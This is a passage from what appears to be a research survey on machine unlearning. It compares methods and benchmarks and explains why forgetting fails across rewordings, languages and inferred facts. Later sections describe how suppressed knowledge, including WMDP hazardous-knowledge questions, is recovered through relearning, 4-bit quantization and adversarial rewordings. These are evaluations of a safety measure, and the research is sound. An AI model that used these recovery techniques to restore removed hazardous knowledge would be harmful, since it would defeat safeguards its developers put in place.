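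On a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, LOCUS lowered average accuracy on WMDP's three subjects from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general ability. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 39.8% and kept 87.4%. Because both methods lowered accuracy by about the same amount, this comparison of retention is fairer than most. Results on two smaller models were similar. However, Das and Roy measured retention with general tests, which can miss damage to adjacent subjects, and the model's accuracy after LOCUS was still well above chance.

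The trade-off also returned with attempts to forget more. When 1% of the weights could change, WMDP accuracy was 41.2% and the model kept 96.1% of its general ability. Allowing 5% to change lowered WMDP accuracy by another 2.4 points, but it also lowered general ability by 4.3 points.

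## Why does forgetting fail on inputs unlike those used to unlearn?

An unlearning algorithm trains on a limited set of forget and retain examples, but people can ask the finished model anything. Suppose the hospital unlearns a record by training on questions that name the patient and ask for her diagnosis. A doctor might instead ask which patient has the disease, or why this patient takes a certain drug. The model should be unable to answer either question, but it should still answer questions about the disease, other patients with the same surname, and everything else it learned.

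*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh et al., 2026) describes unlearning as an asymmetric generalisation problem. Forgetting has to carry over from a few questions to every way of asking for the same facts. Otherwise the model can still reveal them when asked differently, which is called *under-forgetting*. Retention has to carry over from a sample, the retain set, to all the model's other knowledge, which nobody can list. If it doesn't, the model also loses knowledge that the retain set didn't cover, which is called collateral forgetting.

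A method that makes certain answers unlikely must choose how many to suppress. If it suppresses only the original wording, the model can still give a paraphrase, but a wider range may include answers that the retrained model would give. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, prove a lower bound on the resulting error. Let ρ be the probability that the retrained model gives to the suppressed answers, and α the highest probability the method allows them. When α is below ρ, the unlearned and retrained models' probabilities must differ by at least ρ − α. If the retrained model would give one of those answers 30% of the time and the method allows 5%, the error is at least 25 percentage points. The bound doesn't show how often real requests create such an overlap.

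### Questions about the Challenger disaster

Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, a benchmark with its own training data, around four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts to forget, and each fact has three types of question:

- **Direct:** how many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?
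- **Reverse:** which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?
- **Indirect:** how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 happen?

Indirect questions, which appear only in the test, leave out the topic's name, so the model has to work out which event each one refers to. Every question comes in 15 wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them gets the model to reveal it.

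The retain questions cover 16 levels of distance from the topic. The closest are about other facts to do with the shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight. More distant questions cover the shuttle Columbia, then other accidents and space missions. Some retain questions have only their form in common with a forget question (how many seconds did Usain Bolt take to run 100 metres?), or only a word (how deep is the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean floor?). The rest test general knowledge. The five most distant levels appear only in the test.

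To see what a simpler benchmark would miss, Peleg and colleagues first trained each method on direct forget questions and retain questions about related topics. They then repeated the training with SUITE's full training data. These are the percentages of Challenger facts that a Llama model with 3 billion weights still revealed:

| Method | Simple training: direct | Simple training: direct or indirect | Simple training: reverse | SUITE training: any question |
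|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 12% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 92% | 36% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

After RMU, the model still revealed one of the 25 facts on direct questions, 19 more on indirect questions and all 25 on reverse questions. RMU's changes seem to depend heavily on the topic's name. They disturbed the model's answers wherever "Challenger" was capitalized but had no effect when it was in lower case. Unlike direct questions, indirect and reverse questions don't contain the name. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because SUITE's training data includes reverse questions, and after RMU was applied with that data, the model still revealed 96% of the facts on them.

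The reverse questions may overstate what the models remember. Only two space shuttles were lost, so a model that had forgotten every detail could still guess the Challenger in one of 15 attempts. SUITE has no retrained model for measuring how often that would happen. The answers to the indirect questions are much harder to guess.

Simple training also damaged retention in ways that a simple test would not detect. The original model correctly answered 44% of the closest retain questions, which were about the shuttle itself. After unlearning, the six methods scored at most 16% on these questions, and four scored 0%. Gradient difference also cut accuracy from 36% to 6% on questions that resembled the forget questions only in form. When Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger", every method except JensUn++ gave a wrong answer or gibberish.

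Training on SUITE reduced under-forgetting for every method except RMU. It also raised gradient difference's average accuracy on the retain questions from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% before unlearning. NPO forgot far more with SUITE, but its retain accuracy slipped from 41% to 40%. Much of the algorithms' apparent weakness therefore comes from training data that doesn't show the model where the forgotten topic ends.

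### JensUn++

JensUn++ trains the model to refuse forget questions and to keep its original output probabilities on retain questions. Like its predecessor JensUn, it measures both goals with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Here p and q are probability distributions, m is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result lies between 0 and log 2, so neither loss can grow without limit, unlike the loss in gradient ascent.

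JensUn often produced irrelevant text instead of a refusal. For JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues took the refusal from the original model's replies to questions about things that don't exist, such as "I am unable to verify this information." They also trained the model to switch to the refusal after it had begun a correct answer. To stop either forgetting or retaining from dominating training, they multiplied the forget loss by the ratio of the retain gradient's length to the forget gradient's length. If the forget gradient is ten times as long, the factor is 0.1. They also paired each retain question with a forget question in the same style, so that the model couldn't use style to decide when to refuse.

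In the main test, the Llama model had to forget all four topics one after another:

| Method | Facts revealed | Gibberish on forget questions | Retain accuracy | Closest retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 95% | 0.4% | 53.2% | 44.0% |
| Gradient difference | 38% | 84.1% | 47.4% | 17.3% |
| NPO | 29% | 25.3% | 43.3% | 24.0% |
| PDU | 33% | 79.6% | 51.8% | 30.7% |
| JensUn | 14% | 77.2% | 50.0% | 25.3% |
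| JensUn++ | 3% | 0% | 51.6% | 38.7% |

Asking questions in French or Spanish, through role-play or with other adversarial wordings raised the share of revealed facts by at most 2 percentage points for any method. A Ministral model unlearned with JensUn++ also revealed 3% of the facts, but its accuracy on the closest retain questions fell from 38.7% to 29.3%.

These results are much better than most methods achieved in earlier comparisons, but they cover only 100 facts and models with at most 9 billion weights. JensUn++ also teaches the model to refuse, so the forgotten facts may still be in the weights. And somebody has to write the graded retain questions for every new topic, which would be a lot of work for a hospital with frequent deletion requests.

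### Suppressing words instead of facts

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested how far forgetting depends on the format of a question. They made models forget 200 famous people and asked for the same knowledge in four formats. The table shows how much the probability of the correct answer fell on a Llama model with 8 billion weights:

| Method | Ordinary question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Answer spelled letter by letter |
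|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| ROCR | 71% | 60% | 25% | 29% |

Refusal training used ordinary questions, and its effect weakened as the test format became less like them. It also cut the probability of correct answers to questions the model should still answer, by 48% in the ordinary format but only 5% in multiple choice. The model had apparently learned to refuse questions based on their format as well as their subject.

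Gradient ascent and NPO used running text for training, so they worked about equally well on ordinary and fill-in-the-blank questions. But they lower the probability of particular tokens, and training had not suppressed the labels used in multiple choice, such as "B", or the single characters that make up a spelled-out answer. Multiple choice leaves less room for a drop, because guessing among four options would give 25%. A fall from the starting probability of 71% to 25% would be a relative drop of about 65%, the most possible, so a drop of 6% is still tiny.

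Ye and colleagues' method, ROCR, edits one weight matrix to change how the model represents the person. For example, it turns the internal representation of Stephen King into that of Donald Trump, so the model retrieves facts about the wrong man. ROCR caused more forgetting than the other methods in all four formats and lowered the probability of retained answers by at most 8%. But it affected ordinary questions nearly three times as much as multiple-choice ones.

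Unlearning may also change which words in a question the model responds to. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured how much each token of a prompt supports an answer:

contribution = log probability of the answer with the token − log probability without it

Zhang and colleagues call the tokens with the largest contributions *key tokens*. If deleting "Scotland" from a question about nurses' pay lowers the log probability of the answer from −0.2 to −1.5, the token's contribution is 1.3. On questions about news articles, the models relied on much the same key tokens as before unlearning in 70% of the cases where they still answered correctly, but in only 35% of the cases where they had forgotten the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly breaks the link between key tokens and the answer. But after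 unlearning, they computed the key tokens for the model's new answer, and a different answer would probably depend on different words anyway.

Their recovery test is stronger evidence. Drawing the model's attention to the original key tokens, without changing any weights, recovered an average of 51% of forgotten answers on news, 31% on the Harry Potter books and 54% on WMDP. Sampling several answers recovered 34%, 15% and 31%, respectively. Some of the WMDP recoveries are probably lucky guesses, because the team tried several combinations of key tokens on questions with only four options.

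The key-token account also suggests a cause of collateral forgetting. The forget loss penalises a model's use of every token in a forget text, including common words such as "when" and "get" that the model needs for other text. In the collapses that Zhang and colleagues examined, the model ignored the entire prompt and produced nonsense.

Adversarial prompts seem to recover even more, although the size of the effect is uncertain. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to reword 40 TOFU questions in eight styles, including role-play and appeals to authority. After unlearning with NPO, SimNPO, RMU and a related method called AltPO, the attacks succeeded 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 87.5% before. Three of the four methods had scored above 0.9 on TOFU's p-value.

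Part of that contrast comes from the measurements. A significance test based on 40 questions is easy to pass. An attack counted as successful if a judge model gave the reply a leakage score above 0.2 out of 1. A human check of ten replies differed from the judge on three, including two plausible but wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks. In the showcase example, the model reveals that the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. A success rate for a retrained model would show how much of the 73% to 84% is guesswork, but Gupta and colleagues compare only with the original model. Plain rewordings also succeeded 78% to 83% of the time, so the adversarial styles added little.

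### Other languages and scripts

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on new facts in one language, unlearned the facts in the same language and tested the result in 174 combinations of language and script. They stopped each method once it had closed 95% of the gap to the retrained model in the original language, so the methods are comparable. For every other language they computed

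residual access = (p_unlearned − p_retrained) / (p_original − p_retrained)

where p is the average probability of the correct answer. If p was 0.9 originally, is 0.3 after unlearning and would be 0.1 after retraining, residual access is 0.2/0.8, or 25%, and the method has removed 75%.

| Method | Removed: original language | Removed: question in another language | Removed: question and answer in another language | Residual access in the worst language |
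|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 96% | 111% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 75% |

A figure above 100% means that the correct answer became less likely than in the retrained model. Gradient difference therefore transferred best but also suppressed the correct answer too much. The models also had less to forget in other languages, because fine-tuning had raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language, compared with 0.82 in the original language. RMU's remaining 36% is a share of that smaller gain.

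Changing a question's script can be enough to recover an unlearned fact. In one example, Skow and colleagues used Hindi questions written in Latin letters for unlearning. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the question in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in the usual Hindi script.

Forgetting can fail in a language not used for unlearning, probably because a model stores a fact in partly separate ways for different languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) suggests that forgetting carries over where two languages rely on the same weights and leaves traces of the fact where they don't. Consistent with this, *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that forgetting stayed mostly within one language, with some transfer between similar ones such as English and French. In *Behavioral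 Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), transfer between two languages also depended on which one the researchers used for unlearning.

Gupta and colleagues seem to contradict this, because only 2.95% of their translated questions produced a leak. They counted a leak when the reply shared enough words with the reference answer, and they found none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. If the models replied in those scripts and the reference was in English, even a correct reply could share almost no words with it.

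Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in every language, an obvious remedy, did more damage to retained facts and to the model's ability to write in several languages. Their alternative, COVER, unlearns in a few languages whose internal representations are close to those of many others. It lowered average residual access in the remaining languages by 8% to 27% compared with selecting languages uniformly.

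Forgetting can also spread further than intended. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested six methods in ten languages. Facts meant to be forgotten everywhere survived in some languages, and blocking a fact in only one language also affected others. Blocking a fact in one language doesn't correspond to any retrained model, so Shao and colleagues treat it as a stress test. They also paired each topic to be forgotten with a similar one to keep, such as Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton. Scores on general multilingual tests could stay almost normal while knowledge of the similar topic was badly damaged.

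### Facts that follow from other facts

Even if a model forgets a fact in every wording and language, its other knowledge may imply the fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter books. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. Qian and colleagues exploit the same weakness with multi-hop questions, and *UIPE* (2025) also found that models could rebuild forgotten knowledge from related knowledge.

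Whether this is a failure depends on the task. A model retrained without the one sentence about the siblings could still infer the relationship, so example removal doesn't require blocking that inference. For knowledge removal, *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a stricter standard called *deep unlearning*, under which nobody should be able to deduce the target from the facts that remain. To meet it, the model has to lose some facts that are harmless in themselves.

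Wang and colleagues try to keep that loss small. They search for chains of facts that imply the target and estimate how confident the model is in each fact. They then remove the set of facts with the lowest total confidence whose removal breaks every chain. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.7 that he is Ginny's, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.6 that she is Ginny's. There are two chains, one through each parent. The four facts have a total confidence of 3.0, but removing only the two about Ginny's parents, which total 1.3, breaks both chains.

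They tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books with two large models. These are the results for NPO with a retain loss:

| Model | Facts removed | Weakening of supporting chains (1 = complete) | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 27 billion | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen, 27 billion | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% |
| Qwen, 27 billion | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.88 | 89% |
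| Gemma, 31 billion | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma, 31 billion | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma, 31 billion | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.58 | 84% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut reduced forgetting only slightly and kept most of the nearby knowledge. On Gemma, it left many chains partly intact. The table understates the loss of knowledge because its "nearby answers" exclude the supporting facts themselves. The chain score measures whether the model still holds the supporting facts, not whether it would combine them. But a user can combine them. If the model still names the parents of both children, the user can work out that they are siblings, however the model answers a direct question about it.

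### Harmless questions next to forgotten material

Retention can fail because of the text around a question. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked models which pigment makes plants green. After RMU, the model correctly answered chlorophyll. When the same question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity, it produced "This is a saaaa". They measured the effect on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%:

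| Method | MMLU alone | Forget-related content in the question | WMDP question placed first | Harmful-sounding biology cue placed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4% | 51.5% | 29.4% | 50.0% |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5% | 46.5% | 24.6% | 42.2% |
| RA² | 56.6% | 55.7% | 43.0% | 56.2% |

RMU-LAT, which adds adversarial training to RMU, had the best score of the three on ordinary MMLU questions, but its score fell to chance when a WMDP question came first. *SEPS* (2025), an earlier benchmark with mixed prompts, had shown a similar pattern. When the method had no set replacement answer, a single forget question in the prompt lowered the score on retain questions to the level of the forget questions.

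Ling and colleagues explain the drop by where RMU sends the representation of forget texts. Its random target is far from anything that ordinary text produces, so the later layers can't make use of it, even for a harmless question in the same prompt. Their method, RA², moves forget texts towards the representations of nearby retain texts instead. It stores a set of reference points r from retain texts, picks the few closest to the forget token's representation u, and minimises

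Σ αⱼ (1 − cos(u, rⱼ))

The weights αⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for closer points. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A second term keeps the representations of retain texts unchanged at a later layer. RA² almost eliminated the drop in score in two of the three tests, but the score still fell 13.6 points when a WMDP question came first. An unrelated question can distract any model, so unlearning may not have caused all of that drop.

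### When an image classifier forgets the background

Unlearning can remove the wrong feature from an image classifier. In Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, so a classifier can label most images correctly from the background alone. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, tried to remove a whole class from classifiers trained on data like this. In the class to be forgotten, 99.5% of the images had the typical background.

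An algorithm can raise the loss on nearly all of those images by breaking the link between the background and the class, without removing what the network has learned about the bird. Kwon and colleagues call this *shortcut unlearning*. It can even improve recognition of the forgotten class. Before unlearning, the network mistakes a water bird photographed over land for a land bird because of the background. Once the background has less influence, the network can identify the bird by its shape. Accuracy on such atypical images rose after gradient ascent. A simple classifier using the network's internal representation also became worse at identifying the background, which supports this explanation.

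The retrained classifier never uses the forgotten label, so the target for accuracy on the forgotten class is 0%:

| Method | Waterbirds | BAR (human actions) | Biased NICO++ (objects in varied settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 35% | 59% | 22% |
| Random relabelling | 18% | 25% | 29% |
| SalUn | 37% | 39% | 54% |
| CUPID | 7% | 8% | 8% |

Waterbirds has only two classes, so a classifier retrained without one of them labels every image as the other, which makes the other two collections better tests. CUPID, which Kwon and colleagues designed for this problem, measures how sharply the loss on each forget image rises when the weights move slightly. The loss tends to rise less sharply for images that the network recognises by their background than for the rest. CUPID uses this difference to find the weights that matter most for the class itself and updates them separately from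 those that respond to the background.

Removing a shortcut on purpose is difficult too. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, adapted four unlearning methods to stop classifiers from relying on the background while still recognizing both kinds of bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 12% to between 21% and 39%, compared with 50% for a classifier trained on balanced data. The background was still about as easy to read from the internal representation as before, and amplifying the remaining background signal often brought the old errors back. Kwon and colleagues, however, found that the background became harder to read, so how much of a shortcut unlearning erases probably depends on the method and the data.

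Few studies directly measure how unlearned classifiers behave on shifted images. Some test untypical backgrounds, but even fewer test corrupted images, such as blurred or darkened ones. *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concepts Inference and Data Poisoning* (2024) comes closest to testing corrupted images. On HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, severe changes in brightness left the classifier with higher accuracy on the class it should have forgotten. But the researchers corrupted the images during unlearning, so the experiment shows that poor images make unlearning harder, not that forgetting fails when the test images change. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses "distribution shift" in a different sense, to describe deletion requests that aren't a random sample of the training data. There is little evidence on whether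 a classifier that no longer recognises a face in good light would also fail to recognise it in dim light.

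## Why can forgotten knowledge be restored, and what does resistance cost?

When a model stops giving an answer, the answer may still be in its weights. Unlearning has *suppressed* knowledge if the model no longer expresses it, and *removed* it if no method could recover it from the weights. The hospital's patient may never notice the difference while the model stays on the hospital's own servers. The difference matters once other people can train the model further, because the hospital has published the weights or offers fine-tuning as a service.

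Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine one model that learned the first answer and another that learned the second, and run the same unlearning algorithm on both. The algorithm has removed the fact if the final weights give no clue to which answer the model had learned. In symbols,

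I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. Nobody can compute this for a real language model, so researchers try to recover the facts instead. Success shows that the information was still there, but failure may only mean that the attack was weak.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) added a third level between suppression and removal, where unlearning weakens the internal representation of the knowledge without erasing it. They reviewed three families of gradient-based methods and concluded that none achieves removal, which they define as equivalence to a retrained model.

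A model can closely match the retrained model's outputs and still be easily trained to recover what it was meant to forget. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, which is the best target an unlearning algorithm could have. A few steps of further training still brought the unwanted abilities back. A model's weights can therefore hold something that the retrained model's weights don't, even when the two models behave very much alike.

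### Recovery by further training

Relearning on the forget set can teach a model the material afresh, so Hu, Fu and colleagues left the answers out of the relearning texts in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024). They used gradient ascent to remove ten of TOFU's invented authors from a small model, then trained it on facts about the same authors that never mentioned a particular book by each. After light unlearning, the model could name the missing book more than 70% of the time. Recovery became harder with longer unlearning, and it also declined beyond 40 steps of relearning. In a similar experiment, a model recovered the name "Hermione Granger" after training on passages that didn't contain it.

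On WMDP, Hu and colleagues had a judge model score the relevance of written answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.9. Gradient difference lowered this to 1.1 and NPO to 1.0, but brief training on general public text that didn't contain the answers raised both scores above 5. Because the judge scored relevance, some of the rise may come from the model regaining the ability to write sensible sentences.

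Deeb and Roger designed the split test that Xiao and colleagues later used, which retrains on four fifths of the forgotten facts (here 628 questions) and tests the rest. Three of their four data sets covered knowledge that a Llama model with 8 billion weights had picked up in its original training: the years of historical events, general exam questions and a filtered version of WMDP. They unlearned with RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, and considered only settings that cost at most 5% of retain accuracy. Their measure was

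recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

and it was at least 88% for every method on all three data sets.

The fourth data set consisted of random birthdays for invented people, which the team first taught the model by fine-tuning. These facts can't imply one another, and a model that had never learned them scored at most 31% after the same retraining, little better than the 25% from guessing. Here the recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, so very little of the knowledge returned after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. They tested only one such data set. But TOFU also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, so its results may make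 unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

The split test can also miss hidden knowledge. If an algorithm hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case for the test. They taught birthdays to the first half of the network's layers, then unlearned some of them in the second half, using other birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

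These 2024 experiments showed that recovery happens, but it depends less on the subject of the training text than results from a benchmark called BLUR suggested. In BLUR's tests, recovery was strongest when the training text shared its subject with the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the related texts came in larger sets and each test ran for one pass through its set, so the model also trained for longer on the related texts. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of steps for each set and took the best result along the way, most of the difference disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as descriptions of Harry.

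Sentence form turned out to matter more. Yoon and colleagues made a model forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. They then trained it either on other questions about the same authors or on questions that asked for the full names of *different* authors. They measured similarity of form as

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other / length of the longer text)

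The questions about other authors' names had a similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, while those about the same authors had a similarity of 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on the same authors recovered nothing, even though those texts contained the forgotten names. Training on the questions about other authors' names restored the forgotten names within a few steps. A company that offers fine-tuning could screen customers' data for forgotten subjects and still miss data like this.

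### Recovery in image models

The clearest evidence that harmless data can restore forgotten examples comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used a range of unlearning methods to lower accuracy on the forget set to about 50%, then trained each classifier on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained from scratch without the forget set stayed at about 50% after the same additional training, so the recovered accuracy can't have come from the retain images alone.

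*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) tests an attacker with even less access. The attacker has the unlearned classifier's weights and knows which category it was supposed to forget, but has no images and no copy of the original model. The tests covered three image collections and three network designs, and changed only the last layer. For several leading methods, the attacker could recover much of the ability to recognise the forgotten category. However, a retrained classifier can also learn to recognise a new category from its general visual features, so the paper counts only recovery beyond that level as evidence of leftover structure. Only some of the methods allowed more recovery than the retrained classifier did.

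Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested whether forgotten knowledge can be restored in models that answer questions about pictures. They applied 13 unlearning methods to a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, aiming to remove the faces of three celebrities and keep those of seven others. Many of the methods were vulnerable to further training, either on pictures like those in the forget set or on different ones. The training labels came from the original model, so this attack requires access to it. Recovery after training on the different pictures is more informative, because pictures of the forgotten people labelled with their names can teach the model those names again.

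### Recovery by rounding the weights

Forgotten knowledge can sometimes be recovered without any training data. People often *quantize* a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantized models that had unlearned the MUSE data with gradient ascent or NPO plus a retain loss. At full precision, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and at 4 bits per weight they kept 83%.

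With N bits, a simple scheme rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of

step = largest absolute weight / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 200, the gap between rounded values is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 8. At 4 bits, both values round to 0 and the change disappears, but at 8 bits they round to 3.1 and 7.8, so most of the change survives. A weight that starts exactly on a rounded value has to move by 12.5 at 4 bits before its rounded value changes, but only by about 0.78 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, a weight that starts at 12 only has to rise above 12.5, so rounding erases most small changes but not all of them.

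The results for the Harry Potter books fit this explanation:

| Model | Verbatim continuation: full precision | Verbatim continuation: 4 bits | Retain questions: full precision | Retain questions: 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent + divergence from original | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO + divergence from original | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |
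| NPO + training loss on retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| Gradient ascent + training loss on retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |

After rounding, the two models that used the divergence were close to the rounded original on both measures. Their retain scores rose because rounding also undid the damage from unlearning. The retrained model's memory of the books barely changed, so low precision alone doesn't create that knowledge. Rounding to 8 bits left most results close to those at full precision.

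Two 4-bit schemes more elaborate than simple rounding gave similar results on the news data. But quantization doesn't always restore forgotten knowledge. Gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss stayed fairly close to the retrained model on the books, and Fan and colleagues found almost no recovery at 4 bits on WMDP.

### Why the changes are easy to undo

One explanation is that the retain loss keeps the unlearned model close to the original. If the retain loss measures divergence from the original model's outputs, it is zero at the original weights and, near them, grows roughly with the square of the change. Take a single weight and move it by d. Suppose this lowers the forget loss by a·d and raises the retain loss by k·d²/2. The total loss is then

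−a·d + λ·k·d²/2

and it is lowest at d = a/(λk). With a = 1 and k = 2, the best change is 0.5 when λ = 1 but only 0.05 when λ = 10. The more strongly a developer protects retention, the shorter the way back to the original model.

Developers also use small learning rates to avoid damaging the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that MUSE, TOFU and RWKU all use peak rates of 0.00001 or less for unlearning, whereas the 8-billion-weight Llama model was originally trained at 0.0003.

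The retain loss can't be the whole explanation, though. When Deeb and Roger removed it, retraining still often restored the forgotten facts. On the historical dates, they applied RMU so strongly that retain accuracy fell to 25%, yet accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining. An algorithm can therefore badly damage a model without removing the knowledge it targets.

Another possible cause is that unlearning ends in a *sharp minimum* of the forget loss, where a small change to the weights in any of several directions raises the loss steeply. If the curvature in one of these directions is h, moving the weights a distance d along it raises the loss by about h·d²/2. A movement of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.5 when h = 100, but only 0.005 when h = 1. Further training on almost anything moves the weights a little, and in a sharp minimum that may be enough to undo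 the forgetting.

In a May 2026 study of relearning, Xiao and colleagues examined which parts of a Llama model's internal representation change. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the model's activations on the forget set vary most. A few *dominant* directions account for most of the variation, and a long tail of *minor* ones accounts for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the representation along the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor directions changed much less during unlearning and recovered less during relearning.

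Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this. If σ² is the variance of the representation along a direction, c is a constant and T is the number of relearning steps, then

share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

Ten steps recover 99% of the change along a direction with c·σ² = 0.5, but only 5% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. By this formula, 1,000 steps would recover the change along the second direction too. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that this may not happen in practice, because minor directions encode details specific to each text, so the updates from different texts largely cancel. Both arguments assume that the network is approximately linear around the original weights and that the attacker's texts vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

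Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in the model's answers. TOFU's answers about names all follow much the same wording ("The full name of the author is ..."), and only the name itself differs. They computed

loss ratio = average loss on the shared wording / average loss on the names

and saw it rise throughout unlearning. The algorithm was making the sentence less probable more than it was making the name less probable. Any text with the same sentence pattern can then repair the wording, and the name follows.

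A small experiment by Hu and colleagues supports the idea that one token can bring back another. They taught a model sequences of common first names that included "Anthony Mark", unlearned the sequences, and retrained the model on passages that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model produced the full pair in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in each sequence, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. The unlearning had made both names unlikely but left the link between them intact.

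### Training for a flatter minimum or for minor directions

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) changes the forget loss so that it stays low over a whole neighbourhood of weights:

minimise over w: [highest forget loss at any w + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ] + λ × retain loss

At each step, the algorithm finds the small change δ that would best undo the forgetting, and updates the weights so that the loss stays low even when δ is applied. This requires an extra gradient computation on the forget set each time.

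Xiao and colleagues' own method, *minor component unlearning* (MCU), targets the knowledge that other methods leave behind. Before computing the forget loss, it subtracts the average representation and the strongest dominant directions, so that the loss mainly pushes on the minor ones. They also tested an earlier method, called CIR, that removes dominant components from the weight updates instead of from the loss. The next table shows accuracy on WMDP's computer-security and biology questions. The base method in every row trains the network's internal outputs on forget texts to be at right angles to the original ones:

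| Method | Security: after unlearning | Security: after relearning | Biology: after unlearning | Biology: after relearning | MMLU (security / biology run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| Base method | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% | 61.8% / 58.7% |
| Base + SAM | 25.6% | 47.4% | 21.8% | 48.5% | 58.0% / 57.5% |
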